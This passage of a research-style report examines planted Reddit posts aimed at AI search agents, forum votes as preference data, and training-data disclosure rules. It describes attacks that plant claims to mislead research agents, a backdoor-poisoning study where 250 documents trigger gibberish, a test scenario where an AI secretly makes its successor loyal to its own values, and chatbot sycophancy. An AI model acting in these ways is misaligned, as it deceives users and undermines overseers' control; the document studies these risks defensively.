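Zhang and colleagues only counted the citations of commercial agents, because attacking the agents would have meant planting false claims on the live web. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's agent therefore looks much less exposed to claims planted on such sites, although it may read pages that it does not cite.

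Ignoring every such site would stop the attack but also discard honest advice. When the researchers tried this with Co-STORM, the reports' average score from an automated grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubt the grader can measure what readers lose when reports leave out firsthand experience. Software that looks for strange wording was bad at catching the planted sentences because they were more fluent than real comments.

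The study also says that a supplements subreddit recognised the problem and changed its rules after early publicity about the research. If that subreddit is r/biohackers, that order of events is doubtful, because its moderators announced their restriction more than two weeks before 404 Media covered the study on 15 June.

### Reddit's campaign against planted posts

On 6 July Reddit announced that its improved automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.2% of the roughly 11 million that people add each day. Reddit also said it was blocking 23 million views of spam and cancelling nearly two million fake votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Its systems now examine accounts as soon as someone creates them, and language models look for coordinated praise that older filters missed.

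Reddit was catching more spam than before, which it attributed mainly to better detection and not to a meaningful increase in spam. The number of posts caught cannot show whether this is right, because either change could raise it. Suppose marketers plant 50,000 posts a day and Reddit catches 30% of them, or 15,000. If its detection rate rises to 50%, it catches 25,000 and misses 25,000. If the rate stays at 30% but marketers plant about 83,000 posts a day, Reddit also catches about 25,000 but misses about 58,000.

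As further evidence, Reddit says users saw 20% less spam. The Star reports that the drop was from a year earlier, while Engadget reports that it was from the previous three months. Either would support Reddit's explanation, but Reddit can presumably count only the spam it eventually recognises, and r/biohackers was worried about posts that looked genuine.

Reddit has also removed whole communities. OtterlyAI, which sells a service that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers, built four subreddits for a 60-day experiment. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that Reddit deleted all four for content manipulation. The subreddits held 240 posts and had received 474 AI citations. However, OtterlyAI had published its method, which made it much easier to catch than a marketer who hides.

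Volunteer community moderators still made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025.

### Where Reddit's interests lie

Advertising gives Reddit a good reason to remove planted posts. A brand that can get a recommendation by posing as a customer has less need to buy an advertisement. Reddit also promotes its users' trust to advertisers. In a survey Reddit commissioned in February 2026, 84% of monthly US users said that researching on Reddit made them more confident about what they bought (PPC Land, 2026). Planted recommendations could weaken that confidence.

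Licensing gives Reddit a weaker reason to act against planted posts. Under a flat fee, they cost it nothing until renewal, when the buyer might offer less for data that contains them. If a contract paid per citation, Reddit would earn as much from a planted post as from an honest one until the developer noticed, and might earn more from a post written for chatbots to quote.

Reddit also benefits from brands' interest in AI answers. At the Cannes advertising festival in June 2025, executives told the Financial Times that brands were considering official Reddit accounts as a way to appear in chatbots' responses. Some of those brands will presumably buy advertisements on Reddit too. Reddit would probably most like brands to post under their own names and also pay for promotion.

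Reddit could face a conflict of interest if a large advertiser's agency were also planting posts, since enforcing the rules might drive the advertiser away. None of the reporting shows Reddit going easier on its advertisers. But Reddit did make spam harder for volunteer moderators to find in 2025, when it let users hide their posting history. Moderators then saw bot farms taking advantage of the feature. Users have good privacy reasons for wanting it, so this does not show that Reddit tolerates planted posts.

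### Planted text in training data

Almost all of this evidence concerns retrieval. The Cornell agents read the planted text while answering a question, and ReachLLM's posts could appear in ChatGPT within a day, far too soon for a newly trained model to be the cause. PPC Land says that older r/biohackers threads are already in AI training data, but it does not identify a model that learned a planted claim. Some planted posts have very probably reached training sets, because Google and OpenAI both have access to Reddit's posts and nobody catches all the spam. It is not known how many did, or whether they changed any model's answers.

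A planted post makes up a much larger share of the text an AI agent retrieves than of the text a model is trained on. In the test of STORM, the added words were about 0.6% of the text the agent retrieved. Marketers would need to plant about 160 million posts and comments to make up the same share of Reddit's 27 billion.

That comparison may understate the risk from training. What a model learns about an obscure peptide brand depends mainly on the passages that mention it. If marketers wrote most of those passages, the model might learn the marketers' version even though their posts were a negligible part of its training data. For a famous product, thousands of genuine opinions would probably outweigh the marketers' posts.

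Marketers have little reason to target AI training, because they would have to wait months for a new model and could not easily tell whether their posts had affected it. The larger risk is probably that posts planted for retrieval can later end up in training data accidentally.

### How quickly the reward can move

Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell in two steps in August 2026, from nearly 4% to around 2.5% on 8 August and then below 1% on 14 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*. Promptwatch had suggested that an error in its own data might explain the drop, but a second tracking company, Brandlight, found a similar one. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports that Reddit's share fell by 88.9% in the week to 16 August, while the shares of other social networks barely moved.

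The first drop coincided with a change in how ChatGPT searches. On 8 August the share of its background searches limited to a single website rose from 0.37% to 16.8%. This change does not explain the larger drop six days later. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, looked for signs that OpenAI had told ChatGPT to avoid Reddit and found none, but OpenAI hides those instructions. OpenAI may have been reacting to planted posts or changed something unrelated.

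The fall in Reddit's share of citations, from 3.83% to 0.52%, could make planted posts unprofitable for marketers. If a post cost $3 and brought in $10 before the fall, it would bring in about $1.40 afterwards, assuming that sales follow citations. A contract that paid Reddit per citation would expose its own income to the same fall. Reddit told Axios that the fall had "no meaningful impact" on its business, because chatbots send it so little traffic.

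The averages also hide large differences between questions. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT searched a single subreddit by name, looked back ten years and took six of its eight citations from there. A marketer in the right niche might therefore have lost nothing.

In June, Manic (2026) predicted in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm* that planting posts would soon stop working, as buying links did after Google's Penguin update penalised it. Even if that is right about Reddit, marketers can move to whichever site chatbots cite next. Wikipedia's editors already report the same kind of promotion.

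### Whether licensing caused the problem

PPC Land argues that the Google and OpenAI deals turned Reddit into a target for marketers by making its posts a privileged source for AI systems. The timing fits, because the market for planted posts has been growing since at least early 2025, after both deals. But AI search was also spreading over the same period, and by the end of 2024 Reddit appeared in 97.5% of Google's results for product reviews. Reddit's rise in Google's rankings began in 2023, before it signed its first licensing contracts.

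AI systems also cite Reddit without a licence. An industry analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues ranks Reddit as the most cited source on Perplexity, which Reddit is suing for allegedly taking its posts without permission. The Cornell agents found their Reddit pages through ordinary Google results. A licence does not guarantee citations either, since ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell by 86% without any announced change to OpenAI's contract. An earlier fall, in September 2025, may have occurred because Google stopped showing 100 results at a time, which made it harder for outside data companies to reach threads lower in the results.

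Reddit's search rankings and chatbots' habit of citing it would probably have attracted these marketers even if Reddit had never sold its data. Licensing may have made the problem somewhat worse by giving ChatGPT a reliable supply of new posts and by publicising how much AI developers valued Reddit. Licensing could have more influence as Reddit closes its remaining public access, because licensed systems would then be the main ones still able to read new threads. If unlicensed chatbots stop citing Reddit in 2027 and marketers keep planting posts at the same rate, that would be much better evidence that the licensed systems are what attracts them.

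## How platform posts and votes become data for training model behaviour

Forum posts can influence a chatbot's behaviour as well as its knowledge. A model trained on them may pick up a way of giving advice or a habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. Alignment-relevant data is data that affects a model's values, honesty, judgement or conduct, and ordinary discussion sites produce a lot of it.

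Votes have the most direct influence on a model's behaviour. They can serve as preference data, a record of which of two or more responses people judged better. A developer uses this data to train a reward model that scores responses, and then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that people prefer the first is

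1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If people choose the first response 70% of the time, training pushes the gap r₁ − r₂ towards ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A gap of zero corresponds to an even split.

### From Reddit summaries to forum votes

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added their own short summaries. The researchers kept 123,169 of them, partly by using only subreddits that the general public could understand. Human annotators, rather than Reddit votes, then determined which summaries of these posts were better. Their comparisons produced about 93,000 training pairs, according to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

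The next year, Anthropic used the votes themselves. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each Stack Exchange answer the score

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number,

plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes scored −1. On this scale, acceptance counts for about as much as doubling an answer's upvotes. The team made 5.8 million training pairs from answers with different scores. For Reddit they used a simpler rule, in which the comment with more upvotes was better, and made 1.1 million pairs.

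The models trained first on these pairs and then on much smaller sets of purpose-made comparisons. The forum votes helped large models learn more from the small sets, even when the subjects of the two datasets had little in common. The votes came from Pushshift and the Internet Archive's copy of the Stack Exchange data dump, two free sources that the platforms have since restricted.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It includes a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, because early comments collect extra votes. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange.

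This rule does not remove every effect of visibility. SHP's creators warn that Reddit users can see a comment's score before they vote, and that a high score attracts more upvotes. They also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. All the posts in SHP date from before 2023, so the dataset cannot show whether licensing has changed how people vote.

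### A label that reverses when nobody changes their mind

Suppose two Reddit comments answer the same question. Of the 800 people who read the first, 5% upvote it, so it scores 40. Of the 875 who read the second, 4% upvote it, so it scores 35. Reddit then changes its ranking, and 500 more people read the second comment. They upvote it at the same 4% rate, which adds 20 votes and raises its score to 55.

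If the developer treats the comment with more votes as the better one, the preference label now reverses, even though readers still like the first comment more. The table compares the rules for turning votes into labels, assuming that nobody has accepted either answer.

| Rule | Label at 40 and 35 | Label at 40 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| More votes wins (Askell and colleagues' Reddit rule) | First is better | Second is better |
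| Rounded logarithm (their Stack Exchange rule) | None, because both score 5 | Second is better, by 6 to 5 |
| SHP, if the second comment is the later one | None | Second is better |
| SHP, if the second comment is the earlier one | First is better | None |

Under the last three rules, the extra votes create or delete a label instead of reversing it. SHP's rule works well when the second comment was posted first, because it discards a misleading pair. When the second comment was posted later, the rule adds a wrong label, because it is based on the assumption that later comments have had less exposure.

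One wrong label among millions makes no difference, and even frequent random errors can weaken a learned preference without reversing it. Suppose readers prefer careful answers to quick ones 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, careful answers win 58% of the recorded comparisons and the gap falls to 0.32, so the reward model still scores careful answers higher.

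A ranking change that always helps the same kind of answer is much worse. If a change favouring quick answers turns a third of the careful answers' wins into losses, careful answers win only 40% of comparisons and the gap becomes −0.41. The developer would then use these votes to train the chatbot to write quick answers, even though the voters prefer careful ones.

### What developers use now

Developers no longer depend on votes, because they can pay people to compare responses or have another language model do it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts human comparisons at $2 to $5 each and model judgements at about a tenth of that, and reports that the two agree 85–90% of the time. Forums already have votes on 15 million pairs. At those prices, that many comparisons would cost $30 million to $75 million from people, or $3 million to $7.5 million from a model.

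Recent open research relies mostly on alternatives to platform votes. The reward model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) was trained on four public collections. One contains comparisons by professional annotators, who also explained their choices. Another pairs computer programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs. *RightDiff* (2026) adds explanations and verdicts written by a large Qwen model, and discards those that contradict the existing labels. Neither paper mentions platform votes when describing its training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) calls SHP and similar specialised datasets less useful for modelling general preferences.

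Human judgement still matters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences as the main training signal and a language model's quality scores only as a supplement.

Researchers still use platform votes and awards. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses four of SHP's subreddits, including those for baking and philosophy questions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists a benchmark whose labels come from upvote counts. The dataset in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes 23,498 examples based on Stack Overflow bounties, which are reputation points that users offer for a good answer.

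The best evidence that votes remain useful to a major developer comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They tested how often it picked the better of two responses on standard benchmarks. The table gives its accuracy on three of these benchmarks.

| Source of votes | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
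|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 66.1% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 76.7% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Stack Exchange did best, probably because of its stricter quality control, as Wang and colleagues suggest. When they used an existing reward model to remove doubtful pairs, the Quora results improved on every benchmark, but the Stack Exchange results improved much less. A platform's moderation therefore seems to affect how useful its votes are for training.

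The mathematics result suggests that voting habits in one community can influence how a model judges responses on unrelated subjects. But SHP's creators report that their smaller models predicted votes poorly on a subreddit unrelated to their training data. The difference might come from the forums, the models or the tests.

The Qwen team then used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs to train models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared two reward models trained on the company's own preference data, one of which had first been trained on the votes. A chatbot trained with that reward model did better on all five of the company's internal tests, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code. It gained 4.6 points on creative writing.

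Pairs separated by only one or two votes were about as useful as pairs separated by more than ten. Ordinary noise in the votes therefore seems tolerable, and a developer would have little reason to discard a pair with, for example, 40 and 35 votes. But all the groups came from the same network, so this comparison could not reveal a bias that affected every group.

The reward models also favoured long answers. Early in training, one was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. More training reduced this bias. A site design that brought long answers more votes could therefore have an exaggerated effect on a reward model with little training.

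More votes made the models better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but did not steadily improve their scores on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues note that developers can now check mathematics and code with fixed rules, and facts by looking them up. Votes may therefore help most in subjects where developers have the best alternatives to votes, although the gain in creative writing is an exception.

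Reddit's votes look less valuable than Stack Overflow's for training reward models, and the Qwen team left Reddit's out of its large training run. Google and OpenAI do not seem to have said whether they train reward models on Reddit votes. If they do, they presumably combine the votes with other preference data, which would limit the effect of any one ranking change.

### Advice and moral judgement

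A question about a quarrel with a friend usually has no right answer, so developers and researchers have to decide whose judgement to use. One common source is r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Askell and colleagues left it out of their Reddit voting data because it overlapped with a dataset they were using for moral judgement, but they included subreddits for relationship advice and social skills.

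Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used the subreddit to measure sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter or agree with users too much. They gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. They then used another language model to classify whether each reply affirmed the author's behaviour, and checked its judgements against people's. On average, the chatbots affirmed the behaviour in 51% of cases.

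The Decoder reported one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

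These ratings suggest that a developer who rewards the responses chatbot users rate highly may train the model to take the users' side. People who vote on r/AmITheAsshole are outside the conflict and have less reason to flatter the person asking. Their votes could help correct sycophancy if the community's judgement is sound.

The verdicts still reflect a particular group of people. For a separate set of general advice questions, the human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. These answers probably reflect American norms, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The published study found similar results on the r/AmITheAsshole posts when paid online workers judged them instead of Reddit's voters.

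A change in who posts on r/AmITheAsshole would also move the yardstick. Suppose that 60% of the posts judged wrong are clear cases, which chatbots affirm 35% of the time, and 40% are borderline cases, which they affirm 75% of the time. The overall rate is

0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 75% = 51%.

These shares are invented, but they give the study's average. If a change to Reddit's feed then attracted people with more dramatic stories, clear cases might rise to 80% of the total. The same chatbots would affirm only 43% of posts and would look less sycophantic, even though they had not changed.

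A change in who votes could have a similar effect. If more forgiving voters decided that half of the authors in borderline cases had done nothing wrong, those posts would drop out of the test and the rate would fall to 45%. Judgements by paid workers could reveal a shift among voters, but they would not correct for a change in the posts unless the researchers kept the mix of cases constant.

### Text about AI in pretraining

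Posts can also influence model behaviour without votes, because models learn from the text during pretraining. If much of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, a model might learn that AI assistants act this way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

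The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

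| Training text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good ones changed the answers to the other questions. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining was also better than the ordinary one, but some models that received bad examples only late in training remained worse.

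Adding good examples only near the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and required about a tenth as much added text. After post-training, models given the examples late chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given them throughout. Adding the examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

The experiment used small models that answered simple two-option questions. The results may not apply to a large model that works for hours with tools, or to one that has had the more extensive post-training common at leading laboratories. Still, the experiment is good evidence that how people write about AI can affect how a model behaves.

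In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many harmful documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. One hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

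### Gradual commercial changes

The two pretraining studies are evidence against assuming that a platform has negligible influence just because its posts are a small share of the training text. But neither study tested the kind of change that licensing might cause, which is a slight shift across millions of ordinary posts over several years.

The documents in Souly and colleagues' study all taught the same unusual response to the same phrase, and the models had little other training text about that phrase. A vast number of posts give advice about quarrels, and a few hundred new ones would have to compete with all of them. The finding that a fixed number of documents is enough therefore probably does not apply to a general change in tone or judgement. It may apply better to planted posts about an obscure product, although a false belief about a product also differs from a hidden trigger. In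 a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the response to the trigger.

The text Tice and colleagues added was much more concentrated than a platform would be likely to produce by accident. They wrote about 2,800 documents for each test question, all favouring the same choice. Suppose Reddit supplied 5% of a model's pretraining text and a new rule changed 2% of Reddit's posts. The rule would affect 0.1% of the text, a tenth of the share in the experiment, and most of those posts would be about subjects such as laptops and recipes. These figures are invented, but an accidental effect on how a model behaves as an AI assistant would probably be much smaller than the effects Tice and colleagues measured.

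Votes seem a more likely route for gradual changes, because preference datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections and one platform can supply a much larger share of them. All 15 million pairs in the Qwen team's first stage came from Stack Exchange. A ranking change that consistently favoured one kind of answer could have biased that whole stage, though Qwen's own preference data came afterwards and might have corrected it.

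A developer that noticed an unwanted change could probably correct it with its own examples, as the late additions in Tice and colleagues' experiment suggest. The change would be harder to notice if the developer trained a chatbot on votes from a changed community and then tested it against the same community's verdicts. If r/AmITheAsshole became more forgiving, a chatbot trained on its votes would become more forgiving too, so the chatbot's judgments would still match the community's in the test.

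## What records show where the data came from

A developer that buys a forum's posts receives text, dates and votes, but these are not enough to show why people wrote the posts. A comment recommending a brand of boiler valve reads the same whether a plumber wrote it from experience, a marketer planted it or a member posted it to earn a fee. To tell these apart, the buyer needs provenance, meaning a record of who made the data, the rules and rewards they worked under, and any later changes to it.

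### Records that could reveal shaping

An auditor checking whether a platform had shaped its content for data buyers would need most of the records in this table.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies, made soon after people post | Whether posts later changed or disappeared | The platform, its data customers and a few outside archives |
| Past moderation rules, including private instructions | Whether a rule came before or after a contract | The platform and some moderators |
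| Ranking changes and views per post | Whether an answer won votes through quality or exposure | The platform |
| Payments to contributors | Whether the platform rewarded volume, popularity or something else | The platform and the people it paid |
| Deletions and edits, with reasons | Which kinds of post the platform removed or restored | Mostly the platform |
| Signs of machine authorship, such as account labels and posting patterns | How much of the text people wrote | Mostly the platform |
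| Filters on the buyer's feed | Whether the buyer got the same posts as readers | The platform and perhaps the buyer |

Stack Overflow tells potential partners in *Ongoing community data protection* that its APIs "package and filter data" and can exclude content that is not useful. Such a filter could change what a model learns without changing the public pages, so an auditor who looked only at the website would miss it.

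Outsiders rarely see a data licence, but announcements suggest that a typical one covers permitted uses, price, duration and delivery. Some licences also address deleted posts. A good dataset description also explains how the data was chosen. The description of SHP, for example, explains which Reddit comments were paired and warns about biases in the votes. It could not list Reddit's ranking changes, because Reddit had not published them.

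Documentation for commercial models is usually less detailed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions licensed data and human-preference data as broad categories. Company accounts don't supply the missing details either. In its 2024 share-offering filing, Reddit gave the total value of its licensing contracts but did not name the buyers.

### The EU's training summaries

Since 2 August 2025, any company that releases a new general-purpose AI model in the European Union has had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Companies generally have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

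Companies must publicly summarize their training data using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, including post-training, but does not require companies to describe content that a model retrieves but does not learn from. The summary could therefore leave out a deal that paid a forum per citation, the kind of deal most likely to affect the forum's content.

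The table compares some of the template's requirements with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Source of data | What the template requires | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links | Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages |
| Licensed content | Yes or no, and the type of media | "Other", with text, image, video and audio ticked |
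| Websites the company crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Kinds of site, such as research repositories and community sites |
| Machine-generated data | Names of publicly available models used | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |

The template requires the least detail about licensed content. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the contracts because they are parties to them. This reasoning makes sense for a photographer who licenses their own pictures, but much less for Stack Overflow, where contributors own the posts and the company signs the deals.

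Under the rule, the public could also learn less about where data came from when a developer switches from scraping to licensing. A developer that scrapes a large forum may have to list the forum's domain name, but one that pays for the same posts does not have to name the forum.

To explain its "Other" answer, OpenAI said that its partnerships may include rights to show content to users, access to non-public material "such as archives and metadata", or both. The metadata could include votes, but OpenAI did not say so. Its explanation does not show whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on licensed posts from Reddit or Stack Overflow, or only displayed them in ChatGPT.

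Like OpenAI, Google (2026) described the sites it crawled for Gemini by sector, such as education and government. In August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the websites it crawled. The lab also found that most developers using Common Crawl did not specify which version. Common Crawl releases new versions regularly, so an auditor cannot work out which pages were in the training data without knowing the version.

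More companies now publish summaries. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four labelled summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. The AI Accountability Lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and summaries are apparently missing for another 46 models. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A and an A+.

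These grades mostly measure how well a company filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues scored optional questions as compulsory to reward companies that volunteered more information, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law. A high grade may not reveal much about the data either. Bria AI earned a B+ and an A for an image model trained only on licensed data, partly because the template required so little information about that data.

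The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These requests may produce lists of crawled websites, but they are less likely to reveal who sold data to whom, since the summary template does not require that.

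### California's disclosure law

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. As written, it requires more disclosure than the EU's rule on licensed data, because developers must describe the sources or owners of their datasets and disclose whether they bought or licensed them. It may also apply to companies that substantially modify another developer's model, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026).

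However, developers only have to publish a "high-level summary". The law does not define "high-level" or include its own compliance mechanism, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. The law firm Davis+Gilbert adds that the law sets no specific penalty. The state could presumably still try to enforce it through general consumer-protection law.

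OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published disclosures by the deadline under California's training data law, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms and left out details of particular datasets. xAI sued to overturn the law, but a federal judge refused to block its enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California's Data Transparency Law*.

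A developer could comply fully with both laws without disclosing how it pays a platform. Researchers at Stanford's CRFM tried to measure this voluntary disclosure in an index of AI companies' transparency. Their *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero on the question of whether it describes what it pays its main sources of licensed data. A company could earn that point just by stating that its contracts prohibited disclosure.

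### Audits of permission

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, has done some of the largest outside audits of AI training data. Its first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and many of the licences they did list were wrong. A developer relying on those listings could easily have trained on data without permission.

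*Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in common training collections. Between 2023 and 2024, new robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of the text in one of these collections, C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. The two kinds of restriction often conflicted, so a crawler could obey robots.txt and still break a site's terms.

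*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (2024), a later audit by the group, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of these datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. People who repackaged the content had often lost track of the original conditions.

These audits are old, and many more sites have probably added restrictions since. They are still good evidence that even simple facts about permission can get lost as data moves between organisations. A record of a forum's ranking changes would probably get lost too, unless someone included it with the posts. The audits did not cover platforms' incentives, and outsiders cannot inspect most private licensed datasets in the same way.

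### Licensing and credential standards

Two newer standards could preserve more information. One of them, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), lets publishers set payment terms and attribution requirements for AI developers. It includes a clearinghouse modelled on the organisations that collect royalties for musicians. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among the companies backing it in September 2025, but CJR reported the following month that no major AI company had committed to honouring it.

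RSL records what a publisher wants from developers, but not whether a developer paid or what the publisher promised the people who wrote the content.

Content credentials describe individual files. The main standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record of how someone made and edited a file, including the software they used and any earlier files they built on. The signature makes later tampering detectable. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) explains that the record can also state whether the owner permits AI training.

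Credentials could help the library identify Ana's nine cropped copies of each photograph. If her editing software recorded the original file, the library could link the copies to it and pay her once per photograph. But Ana could remove the records before uploading, and many platforms strip them from files.

One remedy is to keep the records in a separate registry and find them by a fingerprint calculated from the image. This becomes difficult at the scale of AI training. If a system assigns random 64-bit fingerprints to n images, the chance that at least two images share one is about

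1 − e^(−n²/2⁶⁵).

For 5 billion images, that is about 50%. Longer fingerprints and newer methods help, but Balan and colleagues note that many of these methods are proprietary, which makes it harder for registries to work together.

Even a perfect credential would not show that a library paid Ana per file or that a forum's feed had favoured her subject. Someone could add a field for payments, but a marketer posing as a customer would leave it blank. The platform would have to supply information about its rules and rankings.

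### Why platforms keep records private

Platforms have some good reasons not to publish these records. Logs of who viewed a post, or copies of deleted posts, could expose users' private lives. Detailed ranking rules would help marketers who plant posts. Moderators may also have suspended people on weak evidence, so publishing the accusations could harm innocent people.

Platforms also keep prices private to help them bargain, since a developer who knew what another had paid might refuse to pay more. Developers don't want competitors to know what is in their training data, and the Commission cited trade secrets when it decided not to require developers to disclose the exact mix.

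Some of the missing information is much less sensitive. A platform could publish the dates of its rule and ranking changes without exposing any user. A developer could disclose that it paid a forum per citation without giving the rate. A competitor might still learn something about the developer's strategy from that, but far less than it would from the rate.

Companies may already keep some private provenance records, because they need them for their own contracts. Stack Overflow says that partners who lose access must retrain their models without its data. To enforce this, it would need to know which models were trained on which deliveries of its data. It does not explain how it would check, or say whether any partner has ever had to retrain.

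### A study that could detect shaping

A convincing study would compare similar communities before and after a payment change that affected only some of them. Unsplash made such a comparison possible by releasing only some of its photographs. A licence for all of Reddit can't be studied this way because it covers every subreddit at once.

Usage-based payment offers a way around this, because AI systems fetch some subjects much more than others. Suppose a forum signs a contract that pays per fetch, and chatbots often fetch its home-repair threads but rarely its poetry threads. A second forum covers both subjects but has no contract. Researchers record the share of new threads that open with a short summary, which a chatbot can easily quote.

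| Community | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home repair, licensed forum | 10% | 22% | 12 |
| Poetry, licensed forum | 8% | 13% | 5 |
| Home repair, unlicensed forum | 10% | 16% | 6 |
| Poetry, unlicensed forum | 9% | 12% | 3 |

The estimated effect of the contract is

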